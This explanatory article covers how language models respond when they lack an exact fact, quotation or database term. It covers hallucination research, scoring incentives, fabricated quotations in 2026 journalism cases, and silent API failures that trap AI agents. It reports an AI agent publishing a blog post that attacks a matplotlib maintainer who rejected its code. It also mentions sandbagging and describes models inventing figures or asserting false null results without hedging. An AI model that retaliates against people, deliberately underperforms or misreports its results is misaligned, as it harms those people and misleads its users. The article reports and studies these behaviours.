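# How language models signal uncertainty when they lack an exact answer or term

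## What a language model can do when it lacks the exact words or facts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a huge body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to look up things that have one exact form, such as the wording of a quotation, a date of birth, the official term for a medical condition, or a figure from a table. Often the model does not have the item, perhaps because its training text never contained it or contained it only once, or because the user forgot to attach the file. The model still has to respond, and the wording of its response may not show the reader that anything was missing.

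Researchers mostly discuss the worst outcome, a plausible falsehood, which they call "hallucination". But a model can also give something close to what the user wanted, and whether that does harm depends largely on whether the reader knows about the substitution.

### The possible responses

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) listed rules that speakers ordinarily follow, including "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." If a user asks a model for that rule word for word, the model may reproduce it exactly, abstain (decline to answer, for example with "I don't know the wording"), or depart from the request in one of four ways. A departure is marked if the output includes a notice of it, and unmarked otherwise.

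| Departure | Unmarked | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: other words, roughly the same meaning | Grice wrote: "Never claim what you cannot support." | Roughly, Grice told speakers not to claim what they cannot support. These are not his words. |
| Substitution: a different item in place of the one requested | Grice wrote: "Do not say what you believe to be false." | I don't have that rule. A neighbouring one is "Do not say what you believe to be false." |
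| Coarsening: a less specific answer | Grice's rule concerns truthfulness. | Grice's rule concerns truthfulness. I can't be more specific. |
| Omission: part of the content left out | Grice wrote: "Do not say that for which you lack evidence." | Grice wrote: "Do not say that for which you lack … evidence." |

The unmarked substitution is the hardest of these to catch because Grice did write the sentence, in the same list, and a reader who searches for it will find it. The omission drops only one word, but the shortened rule permits any claim with even a little evidence behind it, and the ellipsis is the reader's only sign of the change.

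A few pages after stating his rule, Grice also paraphrases it without saying so, repeating it in quotation marks as "Don't say what you lack adequate evidence for". This is harmless because readers can check the original a few pages earlier, but someone who has only a chatbot's version has nothing to compare it with.

A date of birth is hard to paraphrase, but the other departures from an exact answer are still possible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". His birthday is in autumn, so all three were unmarked substitutions. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a coarse but true answer.

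### How people handle the same gap

Grice gives an example of how a speaker answers without knowing an exact fact. A and B are planning a holiday in France, and A wants to visit a friend, C. When A asks where C lives, B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows that this is less informative than A needs. A has no reason to think B is being unhelpful, so A concludes that B does not know the town and could not name one without saying something he lacks evidence for. Grice calls this a clash between being as informative as the situation requires and saying only what one has evidence for.

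So a speaker can signal missing knowledge by giving a coarse answer, without saying "I don't know". But the listener has to assume that B would have named the town if he could. That assumption is less safe with a chatbot, whose vague answer may reflect missing knowledge, an instruction to be brief, or a habit of style. Grice also distinguishes a speaker who quietly breaks a rule, and so is liable to mislead, from one who openly opts out ("my lips are sealed"). This is roughly the same as the distinction between unmarked and marked departures.

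People who speak a second language are a closer parallel, since they often lack the exact word. The linguist Elaine Tarone classified their ways of coping in a scheme that Dörnyei and Scott date to 1977 and count among the most influential in the field. *Communication Strategies in French as a Foreign Language* lists its five categories: avoidance, paraphrase, conscious transfer (translating word for word from the speaker's own language), appeal for assistance, and mime. Tarone's "paraphrase" is broader than the sense in the table above. It includes approximation (saying "opener" for "corkscrew"), circumlocution ("the thing for pulling out corks"), and newly coined words.

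A listener can usually tell that a circumlocution stands in for a missing word, since nobody mistakes a description for the name of the tool. Approximation, which is a substitution in the terms used here, is harder to notice, and a listener who hears "opener" may fetch the wrong object. Avoidance is a kind of omission and may also go unnoticed. A learner who appeals for help ("what do you call this?") relies on the listener to supply the word, and a model can do the same by asking the user a question. However, the learner generally knows which object she means, while a model that lacks someone's birthday may have no definite date to express.

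### Why a fluent answer comes out anyway

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. No separate step checks whether the model has stored the fact it is writing about.

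*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of the argument, illustrates the result with the unfinished sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…". Such sentences nearly always continue with a date, so dates receive most of the probability. If the training text gave the birthday often, the right date receives the largest share. If the text never gave it, the probability is spread thinly over many dates, but the model still picks one, and the finished sentence looks as confident as it would if the birthday had appeared often.

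Spelling mistakes, by contrast, are rare. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains the difference with photographs of pets. Given enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, because the labels follow a pattern. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, no amount of training would help, because nothing in a picture predicts a birthday.

Kalai and his co-authors turn this into a bound. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements and errors half and half, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them: a statement counts as valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible errors. With V as the set of valid statements, they prove that

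error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, and pretraining (the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text) tends to keep it small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Where facts follow no pattern, a model sorts right answers from wrong ones poorly, so it must also generate answers poorly. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. For example, if 20% of birthdays occur once, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

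Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text, whatever order the text is written in. They don't blame generating one token at a time, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. The bound does not make false answers inevitable in a finished product. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. After pretraining, developers train models further in ways meant to reduce false answers, and many products add web search.

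### Estimating how sure the model is

To signal that it lacks a word or fact, a language model needs some sign of the gap. Researchers commonly look for that sign in the model's confidence, an estimate of how strongly the model supports an answer. A model is calibrated if these estimates match how often its answers are right.

One method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts strongly suggest that the model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues tried a small version of this method on four frontier models from late 2025, using the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, because a model that can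 produce the right answer may not do so every time. The method also misses any error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception from its training text.

Token probabilities are another source of uncertainty estimates, and they need only one answer. But a model may divide its probability among many wordings of the same fact, such as "10 December", "December 10th" and longer sentences, so each looks doubtful although all of them agree. Later training can also make the probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward), but matched it less closely afterwards.

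The simplest approach is to have the model state its confidence as a number, such as "90% sure". The model generates this number the same way it generates the answer, and the same training shapes both. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models systematically overestimate their chance of being right, and training on human ratings rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct.

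All three methods have a further problem with quotations, because they are usually used to judge whether an answer is true, not whether its wording is exact. A model may produce the same popular misquotation in every sample, with high token probabilities and a stated confidence of 95%, and correctly convey what the author meant without giving the author's actual words.

### Why common scoring rewards a guess

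Even a model with good estimates of its chance of being right may guess instead of admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

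A penalty for errors lowers the average score of a guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and the chance of being right is p, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L).

| Points lost for an error | Guessing pays above | Average score of a 10% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
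| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

For the 10% guess, any penalty above one-ninth of a point makes abstaining the better choice. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, its older model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model is ahead by two percentage points on accuracy, but if each error loses a point, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

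The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of models' actual behaviour it explains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that developers choose data, methods and finished models with these scores in mind. This is plausible, but the evidence given is mainly that the incentive exists. OpenAI also released a model that abstained on half the questions and lost a little accuracy as a result, so developers can resist the incentive at least sometimes.

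Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for "I don't know", and it also gives none to an answer that leaves out a doubtful detail or asks what the user meant. "Sometime in autumn" scores zero, just like a wrong date. The remedy only partly fixes this because it still sorts answers into correct, abstaining and wrong, categories that Kalai and colleagues concede are incomplete. For example, a paraphrase of a quotation, marked as a paraphrase, doesn't clearly fit any of them.

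### What the developers ask for

Anthropic describes how its models should behave in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026). The passage on partial help, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to "make any ways in which it is failing to do so clear". Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should say that it is holding back. In the terms used here, Anthropic permits omission and coarsening but asks Claude to mark them.

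The passage rules out sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse work while implying that it is the best available. Much of what a model supplies to fill a gap in a quotation or a date is probably not deliberately worse. The phrase "any ways" is broad enough to cover accidental substitutions, but a model can only report a shortfall that it has some means of detecting.

OpenAI summarises the relevant Model Spec rule as a preference for indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification over giving confident information that may be wrong. This covers the birthday the model is unsure of well, but it gives less guidance when the model knows what a quotation means and can't recall its exact wording. Kalai and colleagues describe OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, in which a correct answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one, as vague. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing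 Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star", a target that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to meet.

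## Paraphrases printed as quotations

Readers take quotation marks to mean that the words inside are the speaker's own. A language model generates these marks the same way it generates any other token, so it can put them around a summary or a sentence nobody said. In 2026, several experienced writers published text containing such quotations under their own names. Some of the people they misquoted objected publicly, so these cases are better documented than most chatbot errors.

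### The Ars Technica retraction

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected a code contribution from an account named MJ Rathbun. The account seemed to belong to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. It responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh, who described the incident on his own blog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

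On February 13, the technology site Ars Technica covered the affair in an article by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland. The article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had not written, including "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale." 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives another of these sentences, about how hard it will become to tell human intent from machine output. In a follow-up post, *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh wrote that Ars Technica had never contacted him and that the quotations "never existed".

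Ars Technica withdrew the article. 404 Media reported that this happened later the same Friday, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates it two days later, when editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published an apology. Fisher called the sentences "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* later reported that the site had dismissed Edwards.

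Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces a statement in which Edwards explained what happened. He was in bed with COVID and a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's post to a draft from the day before. He tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for his outline. The tool refused to process the post. He thought content rules were the cause, since the post described harassment, and pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He says that during that exchange he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". He put it in his notes as a quotation and did not check it against the blog.

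Edwards, Fisher and Shambaugh agree that the words were not Shambaugh's, and Edwards and Fisher say they came from an AI tool. Edwards is the only source for the order of events, the refusal and the pasting.

Before Edwards had said anything, Shambaugh offered a different explanation, which he labelled as a guess. His blog blocks automated readers, so he suggested that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotations, and that it could not open the page and "generated these plausible quotes instead". Techdirt later repeated the blocking explanation as fact, in a summary directly under Edwards's apology. But if Edwards pasted the text in, the block could not have kept it from ChatGPT. Edwards's account is the better evidence, since he was there and it reflects badly on him, though no outside source seems to have confirmed it.

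In Shambaugh's version, the model lacked the source and generated text in its place. In Edwards's, the model had the full post in its input and still produced different wording. Edwards's version would be more worrying for anyone who assumes that supplying the document solves the problem.

Edwards did not say in his statement whether ChatGPT had labeled its text as a paraphrase, and neither the statement nor Fisher's note reproduces the exchange. He said he had asked ChatGPT why another tool refused the post, and a summary of the post would be a reasonable part of the answer. ChatGPT may have written "Shambaugh argues that…" without quotation marks, in which case Edwards lost the marking when he moved the text into his notes. Or it may have presented the sentences as direct quotations. The published article would look the same either way, so we can't tell from this case how often chatbots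 leave their paraphrases unmarked.

### Vandermeersch and Rosenbaum

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and later ran the Irish arm of the publisher Mediahuis. By 2026 he was Mediahuis's fellow for "Journalism and Society" and wrote a newsletter about the future of the press. DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026) reports that NRC investigated his work and found fake quotations in 15 of the 53 pieces he had written since October 2025, and that Mediahuis suspended him for using them.

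Euronews (2026) reports that NRC looked for the quotations in the articles and studies that Vandermeersch named as his sources and could not find them. Seven of the people he quoted then confirmed that they had never made the statements. Their confirmation matters because a quotation missing from the cited article might still be genuine and come from somewhere else.

Vandermeersch blamed his reliance on chatbots' summaries of reports, which he used "trusting they were accurate", according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. He said that he should have presented the words as paraphrases and that some reflected his own interpretation, so the chatbots may not have produced all of them.

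One of the people he misquoted was Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University. According to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026), the newsletter had her saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". Bell told NRC she hoped she had never said it, because it made her sound like an idiot. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), she rejects the explanation as well as the quotation. The words could not be a paraphrase, she writes, because there was nothing to paraphrase. She had spent a good while searching for anything she might have said on the subject and found nothing. (In her own essay the phrase has become "immersive knowledge", so even the false quotation has lost a word on the way.)

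Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of reality, had been on sale for five days when a New York Times reporter phoned to ask him where a quotation came from. The book attributed it to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that 26 quotations in the book did not hold up under scrutiny. They had remained in the text through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

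Rosenbaum says he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that it "fixed" some quotations. If so, at least some of the 26 began as genuine quotations that a model reworded while tidying the surrounding prose. By his account, the editors caught dead links, false reference numbers and quotations with no source but missed some errors that read smoothly, which may explain why the reworded quotations stayed in. He is defending his book, but his account is plausible, because if editing removes the clumsy inventions first, those that reach print will be the ones that sound most like the speaker.

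The publishers caught none of these errors themselves. The errors came to light when Shambaugh read an article about himself, when the Dutch freelancer Menno van den Bos grew suspicious of a write-up and began searching, and when a reporter asked Rosenbaum for a citation.

### Altered words and words with no original

Edwards and Vandermeersch both said "paraphrase", which makes the error sound smaller because a paraphrase restates something the speaker said. If a speaker said "we have no money for repairs" and the article prints "we can't afford repairs", the quotation is wrong, but readers still learn roughly what the speaker thinks, and a correction can supply the right words. If the speaker never addressed the subject, the article has made up an opinion for her, which can only be corrected by deleting it.

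An AI-generated summary of someone's views can be presented as a sentence they said. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such incidents in the trade paper Press Gazette, describes a New York Times quotation attributed to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was an AI-generated summary of his views in words he had not used. A summary like this may represent the speaker fairly, but it doesn't correspond to any single sentence they said.

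The Ars Technica quotations seem to belong here too, though they fit imperfectly. Shambaugh's post says that the agent researched him, built a narrative about him and posted it on the open internet, so the article's "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives" is a fair generalisation of his complaint. The article also had him warn that such content "can become part of a persistent public record". The closest line in his post is "Blog posts create permanent documentation of bad behavior", which MJ Rathbun wrote in the attack Shambaugh was reprinting. If ChatGPT drew on that line, the article attributed Rathbun's idea to Shambaugh.

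The quotation that 404 Media found has less basis in Shambaugh's post than the first. It ends with the claim that communities built on volunteer effort "will need tools and norms". The post mentions behavioural norms for agents and a continuing discussion among maintainers, but it doesn't call for tools. So Edwards's word "paraphrased" describes the first quotation reasonably well and the second poorly. Fisher's word "fabricated" is accurate about the wording of both.

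### How often it happens

Individual scandals don't show how common false quotations are. In this case, 15 of 53 pieces (28%) contained at least one, but that is a share of pieces, not of quotations, and it reflects one man's habits.

The BBC published a more direct measurement in February 2025. Its journalists put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and checked the answers. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were either altered or absent from the article. The figure does not separate altered quotations from absent ones.

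A larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC followed in October 2025. In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and major accuracy problems in 20%. Those categories cover much more than quotation, so the figures don't measure the same thing as the 13%. Both studies are at least a year old and tested assistants that their developers have since replaced.

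False quotations also appear in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with AI-generated falsehoods in a party's documents, and it lists false quotations separately from invented cases. The database includes only errors that an opponent or a judge noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and get right, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a filing is to contain a false quotation.

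People misreport their sources too. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two checks of academic papers. One examined 3,347 citations in eight psychology journals and classed 81.2% as accurate. The other examined 250 citations in leading science journals and found errors in 25%. Comparing these figures with the BBC's 13% wouldn't show whether chatbots do better than scholars, because "quotation error" in this literature means that a citation misstates what the source found, whether or not it uses quotation marks. A citation that completely rewords its source still counts as accurate if it reports the finding correctly.

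### Checking a quotation against its source

Checking wording is a simpler job than checking truth, and a short program can do most of it if the source text is available.

1. Normalise both texts. The program converts capitals to lower case, removes punctuation, reduces all spacing to single spaces and rejoins words that a line break has split. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the program divides it there and checks each part separately, in order.
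2. Search the source for the normalised quotation. If the whole string occurs, the quotation is exact.
3. If it does not occur, find the passage that comes closest and measure the edit distance, which is the smallest number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the quotation into that passage.
4. Divide the distance by the number of words in the quotation. Below some threshold the program classes the quotation as altered, and above it as absent.

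For the third step the program fills in a grid. Let the quotation have m words, and let D(i, j) be the smallest number of edits that turns its first i words into some stretch of the source ending at word j. Then D(0, j) = 0 for every j, because a match may begin anywhere in the source, and D(i, 0) = i. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes a word from the quotation
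- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts a word from the source
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if word i of the quotation differs from word j of the source

The smallest value in the last row, D(m, j), is the edit distance.

Suppose a town's spokesperson issues this statement: "The council will review the bridge in spring, but it has no money for repairs." Five articles quote it, and the program uses a threshold of 30%.

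| Printed quotation | Edits / words | Share | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the council will review the bridge in Spring" | 0 / 8 | 0% | Exact |
| "The council will inspect the bridge in spring, but has no money for repairs" | 2 / 14 | 14% | Altered |
| "It has money for repairs" | 1 / 5 | 20% | Altered |
| "We can't afford to fix the bridge" | 5 / 7 | 71% | Absent |
| "Residents deserve a bridge they can trust" | 6 / 7 | 86% | Absent |

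The classes describe only wording. The third quotation is one edit away from the source, but that edit reverses the meaning. The fourth is a fair paraphrase and the fifth is entirely invented, yet both are classed as absent, and no threshold would reliably separate such cases. Raising the threshold to 80% would separate these two, but it would also class as altered many invented quotations that happen to share common words with the source.

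The program would also class both Ars Technica quotations as absent, because they share only scattered words and short phrases, such as "AI agents", with Shambaugh's post. That result would prove that he did not write them, but someone would have to read the post to judge whether they were "paraphrased", as Edwards said, or "fabricated", as Fisher said.

The program also has to search only the document that the article cites, and that document has to predate the article. A search of Shambaugh's whole blog finds one of the false quotations word for word, because he reprints it in his follow-up to disown it. A search of the internet finds more copies in the news coverage.

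An exact match also does not show who was speaking. Shambaugh's original post contains the sentence "It's insecurity, plain and simple", but MJ Rathbun wrote it about him. A program that compares strings would accept it as a quotation from Shambaugh.

Quotations often have no reliable source text to search. A reporter may have heard the words on the phone or at a public meeting, and a podcast may have no transcript, or an automatic one with mistakes. Failing to find a quotation then proves little, and the remaining test is to ask the speaker, as NRC did. If the speaker is anonymous, like the DARPA researcher in Rosenbaum's book, only the author's own records can help.

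The method fails on translated quotations even when the source is available. If the spokesperson had said in Dutch "Wij hebben geen geld voor reparaties", an English newspaper could properly print "We have no money for repairs". None of the six words match, so the edit distance would be 100%. Translating the source first helps a little, but two competent translators rarely choose the same words, so a faithful quotation and a slightly altered one would still look much alike.

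When the wording can't decide the matter, a checker has to compare meanings. Huang and colleagues trained language models to do this for academic citations. The model receives the citing sentence and text from the cited paper, and classifies the pair as support, contradiction or not enough information. This training improved detection. They also tried several ways of adding the paper's full text, and selecting the sentences most similar to its abstract worked best. Such a checker could separate the fair paraphrase about the bridge from the invention, but it would rely on another language model, which also makes mistakes.

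### Letting software copy the passage

These checks all happen after the model has written the quotation. The alternative is to copy every quotation directly from the document instead of letting the model compose it.

An early system of this kind was GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022. It answered questions from web pages and supported each answer with a quotation. The model produced the quotation token by token, and the software blocked every token that would not continue an exact passage from one of the pages. The model could choose where a quotation began and ended but could not change the words in between. Human raters judged the answers plausible and supported by the quotation 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that called for longer explanations. When the system abstained on the third of questions where its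 confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

In a later design, software rather than the model copies the quoted text. Anthropic's Citations feature, released to developers in January 2025, first divides the supplied documents into passages, which are single sentences by default for plain text. The model writes its answer and indicates which passages support each claim, and the software attaches the text of those passages. If the bridge statement were the document, the model could point to the sentence about the review, and the reader would see the spokesperson's own words.

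This would have suited Edwards, who wanted verbatim extracts from a document he already had. Shambaugh's post does not contain the sentence about personalised narratives, so the software could not have attached it. But the guarantee covers only the attached text. The model can still put quotation marks in its own part of the answer, and a reader in a hurry may not notice which words came from the document. A well-designed interface would therefore check those quotations too, or remove the marks from any that fail the exact search.

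Some newsroom developers build their tools on this principle. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* describes a session in which Dylan Freedman and James O'Toole of the New York Times discussed making "invalid states unrepresentable", a phrase from software design. They constrain a tool's output so that an unsupported claim cannot appear as a verified one. Freedman sets a stricter standard for tools that readers use directly than for internal ones, where a reporter can still catch the error. A reporter with a fever may miss it, as the Ars Technica case shows.

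*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on systems that tie a model's text to evidence. Three quarters of the papers dealt with citations and only 13% with quotations. Most systems pointed to a whole document or a paragraph, and only 12% of the studies pointed to a specific sentence. Readers who get a link to a document still have to find the passage and compare the words themselves. Vandermeersch's newsletter shows how long a named source can go unchecked.

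An exact quotation can also be irrelevant or unfair. The first quotation in the table, "the council will review the bridge in Spring", is exact, but it leaves out the half of the sentence that says there is no money. Software that copied whole sentences would avoid that omission, but the sentence before or after can matter just as much. Menick and colleagues made a similar point about GopherCite, noting that a quotation can support a false answer because the page may be wrong, joking, or reporting someone else's belief.

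Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply in his own essay as a quotation, credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The wording may well be exact, but a sentence that ChatGPT generated is poor evidence of OpenAI's position.

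## A search term the database does not recognise

A database search may return nothing for a reasonable paraphrase of a stored term, because the software compares strings of characters, not meanings. For example, a search for "vice_president" can return nobody from a staff database that lists thousands of vice presidents under "vp".

Language models now run many such searches. An AI agent sends its requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. A request has parameters (fields such as job level or company size), and the server replies with data and a status code, where 200 means success. The model finds the available parameters in a schema, a machine-readable description of the service. For some parameters the schema lists every accepted value, and for others it gives only a one-sentence explanation or nothing.

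*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model has to search without the vendor's vocabulary. It opens with four requests to a commercial people-search service, all of which returned code 200 and no error message.

| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

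The vendor writes a range of 51 to 200 employees as "51,200". When the request used a hyphen instead of the comma, the server ignored the size filter and returned vice presidents at companies of every size. About 132,000 of those 160,884 people (82%) should not have been included. The matching counts in the last two rows show that the filter was ignored, but someone who sent only the hyphenated request would have no second count to compare.

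These are silent failures, meaning the output looks normal and no error appears. Li and colleagues consider the ignored filter more dangerous than the empty result, because a careful reader may wonder about a zero. Whether a zero looks suspicious depends on the question, though. A reader would doubt a count of zero vice presidents across all mid-sized companies, but not at one small firm.

### Comparing three requests

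Nobody can tell from a single reply whether the server applied a filter. Li and colleagues therefore compare three requests that differ in one parameter:

- C, the base request, leaves the parameter out.
- A adds a valid value, such as "vp".
- B adds an altered value, such as a synonym, a different format or a misspelling.

Their program reduces each reply to a signature, sig, made up of the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five rows. It then classifies the altered request.

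| Reply to B | Class |
|---|---|
| An error message | Honest error |
| sig(B) = sig(A) | Normalised: the server interpreted the variant correctly |
| No results, although A has some | Silent empty result |
| sig(B) = sig(C) | Silently dropped filter |
| Anything else | Silent coercion: the server interpreted the value as something different |

In the opening example, the server silently returns an empty result for "vice_president" and silently drops the "51-200" filter. If it had interpreted "51-200" as "at least 51", the count would probably have matched neither A nor C, and the program would have recorded a coercion.

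The comparison works only if the valid value changes the results. When sig(A) = sig(C), the test cannot detect a dropped filter, so the researchers excluded 42 of their 135 parameters. Some of the 42 may be filters that the server always ignores, even with a valid value, so the exclusion can only make the measured failure rate too low. Live databases also change during a test. One query returned 3,216,043 records and, two requests later, 3,216,042. The program therefore sends the base request twice and allows for small differences.

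*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) uses a related check that doesn't require a known valid value. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not should equal the number returned without the condition. If a server ignored the hyphenated range in both queries, each would return 160,884 records, and the sum would be twice the correct total. However, this check would miss the "vice_president" failure. Zero is the correct count of records with that label, and every record lacks it, so the sum would equal the total.

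Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs with several kinds of probe and found silent faults in 11. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned counts up to 691 times too large. These APIs are mostly of a different kind from the commercial services in *SilentProbe*, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to a few vendors.

### Values in a sentence and values in a schema

Li and colleagues scored 219 altered requests across 27 vendors and sorted them by where the vendor states its rules. A machine-checkable rule is written into the schema in a form that software can enforce, such as a list of every accepted value (an "enum"). A prose-only rule appears only in a description for human readers. Excluding requests that the server interpreted correctly, servers returned an honest error in all 111 cases involving machine-checkable parameters and failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases involving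 prose-only parameters.

Every request went through Monid, a company that sells access to many vendors' APIs. Monid's software checks each request against the schema before forwarding it, and this check produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, so the vendors never received those requests. These errors mostly show that the software rejects values that are not on its list of allowed values. The 44 silent failures reflect the vendors' own behaviour, because those requests passed Monid's check.

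All four authors list Monid as an affiliation. They disclose this and argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors rather than favourable to Monid. This argument is only partly convincing, since their results still support using a service that checks requests against schemas. They have released the requests with an identifier for each, so outsiders can at least check individual results.

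Li and colleagues also examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions to see how common such rules are. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any machine-checkable rule, and 40.1% of the documents stated at least one rule in prose alone. But only 0.3% of the public parameters had a list of accepted terms that was stated only in prose, compared with 2.4% of those available through Monid. Li and colleagues suggest that programs generate many public schemas from source code, which already contains these lists, while people who write descriptions for AI agents by hand tend to put the terms in a sentence.

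### Twelve models and one example

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues gave twelve models from eight families ordinary requests, such as finding human resources staff at US companies. The models had to fill in a department field whose description read "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The researchers tried words one at a time and found that the vendor accepts at least 17 terms, including "hr" and "it", but returns zero rows for "human_resources", "engineering" and "finance".

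In all 88 attempts, the models sent a department the database did not accept. On two other fields, where the description gave much more of the vocabulary, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. For example, when asked for "catch-all" email domains, they chose the vendor's term "accept_all" 22 times out of 23. So the models could translate a user's words into a vendor's terms when the description included those terms.

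Models tend to send the same words, and the 815 tool calls in this experiment contained only 44 distinct requests, so the 88 failures are not independent evidence. The result shows that a range of models share the same few wrong guesses about one field, but it provides little evidence about the failure rate across APIs in general. Memorising one vendor's terms would not help much. On the service with the department field, even "vp" returns zero results, because the accepted job levels are "junior", "senior" and "executive".

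The researchers showed the models only three parameters, after an earlier attempt with all twenty went wrong. Some models filled in fields whose values they could not have known, such as the code that marks where the next page of results begins. Two models did this in every call and five never did. One model put an asterisk in every field, apparently as a wildcard, although the schema doesn't mention wildcards. A coding assistant does much the same when it invents a value for a missing column.

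### The answers after zero rows

In 192 further runs, software executed each model's request, returned the real result and let the model search again, for up to four turns. Ninety-four of these runs ended with zero rows. A separate model then classified the final answers.

| Outcome in the 94 runs | Share |
|---|---|
| Tried another value before answering | 12% (11 runs) |
| Found any rows by doing so | 0% |
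| Asserted that no such people exist | 41% |
| Asserted this without a hedge | 28% (26 runs) |
| Invented a figure | 12% |

The retries failed because the models tried synonyms. One searched for "information security", then "security", then "infosec", but the accepted term was "it". Another got no results for "engineering", removed the filter, received 42,619,384 rows covering every department, and then tried "technology".

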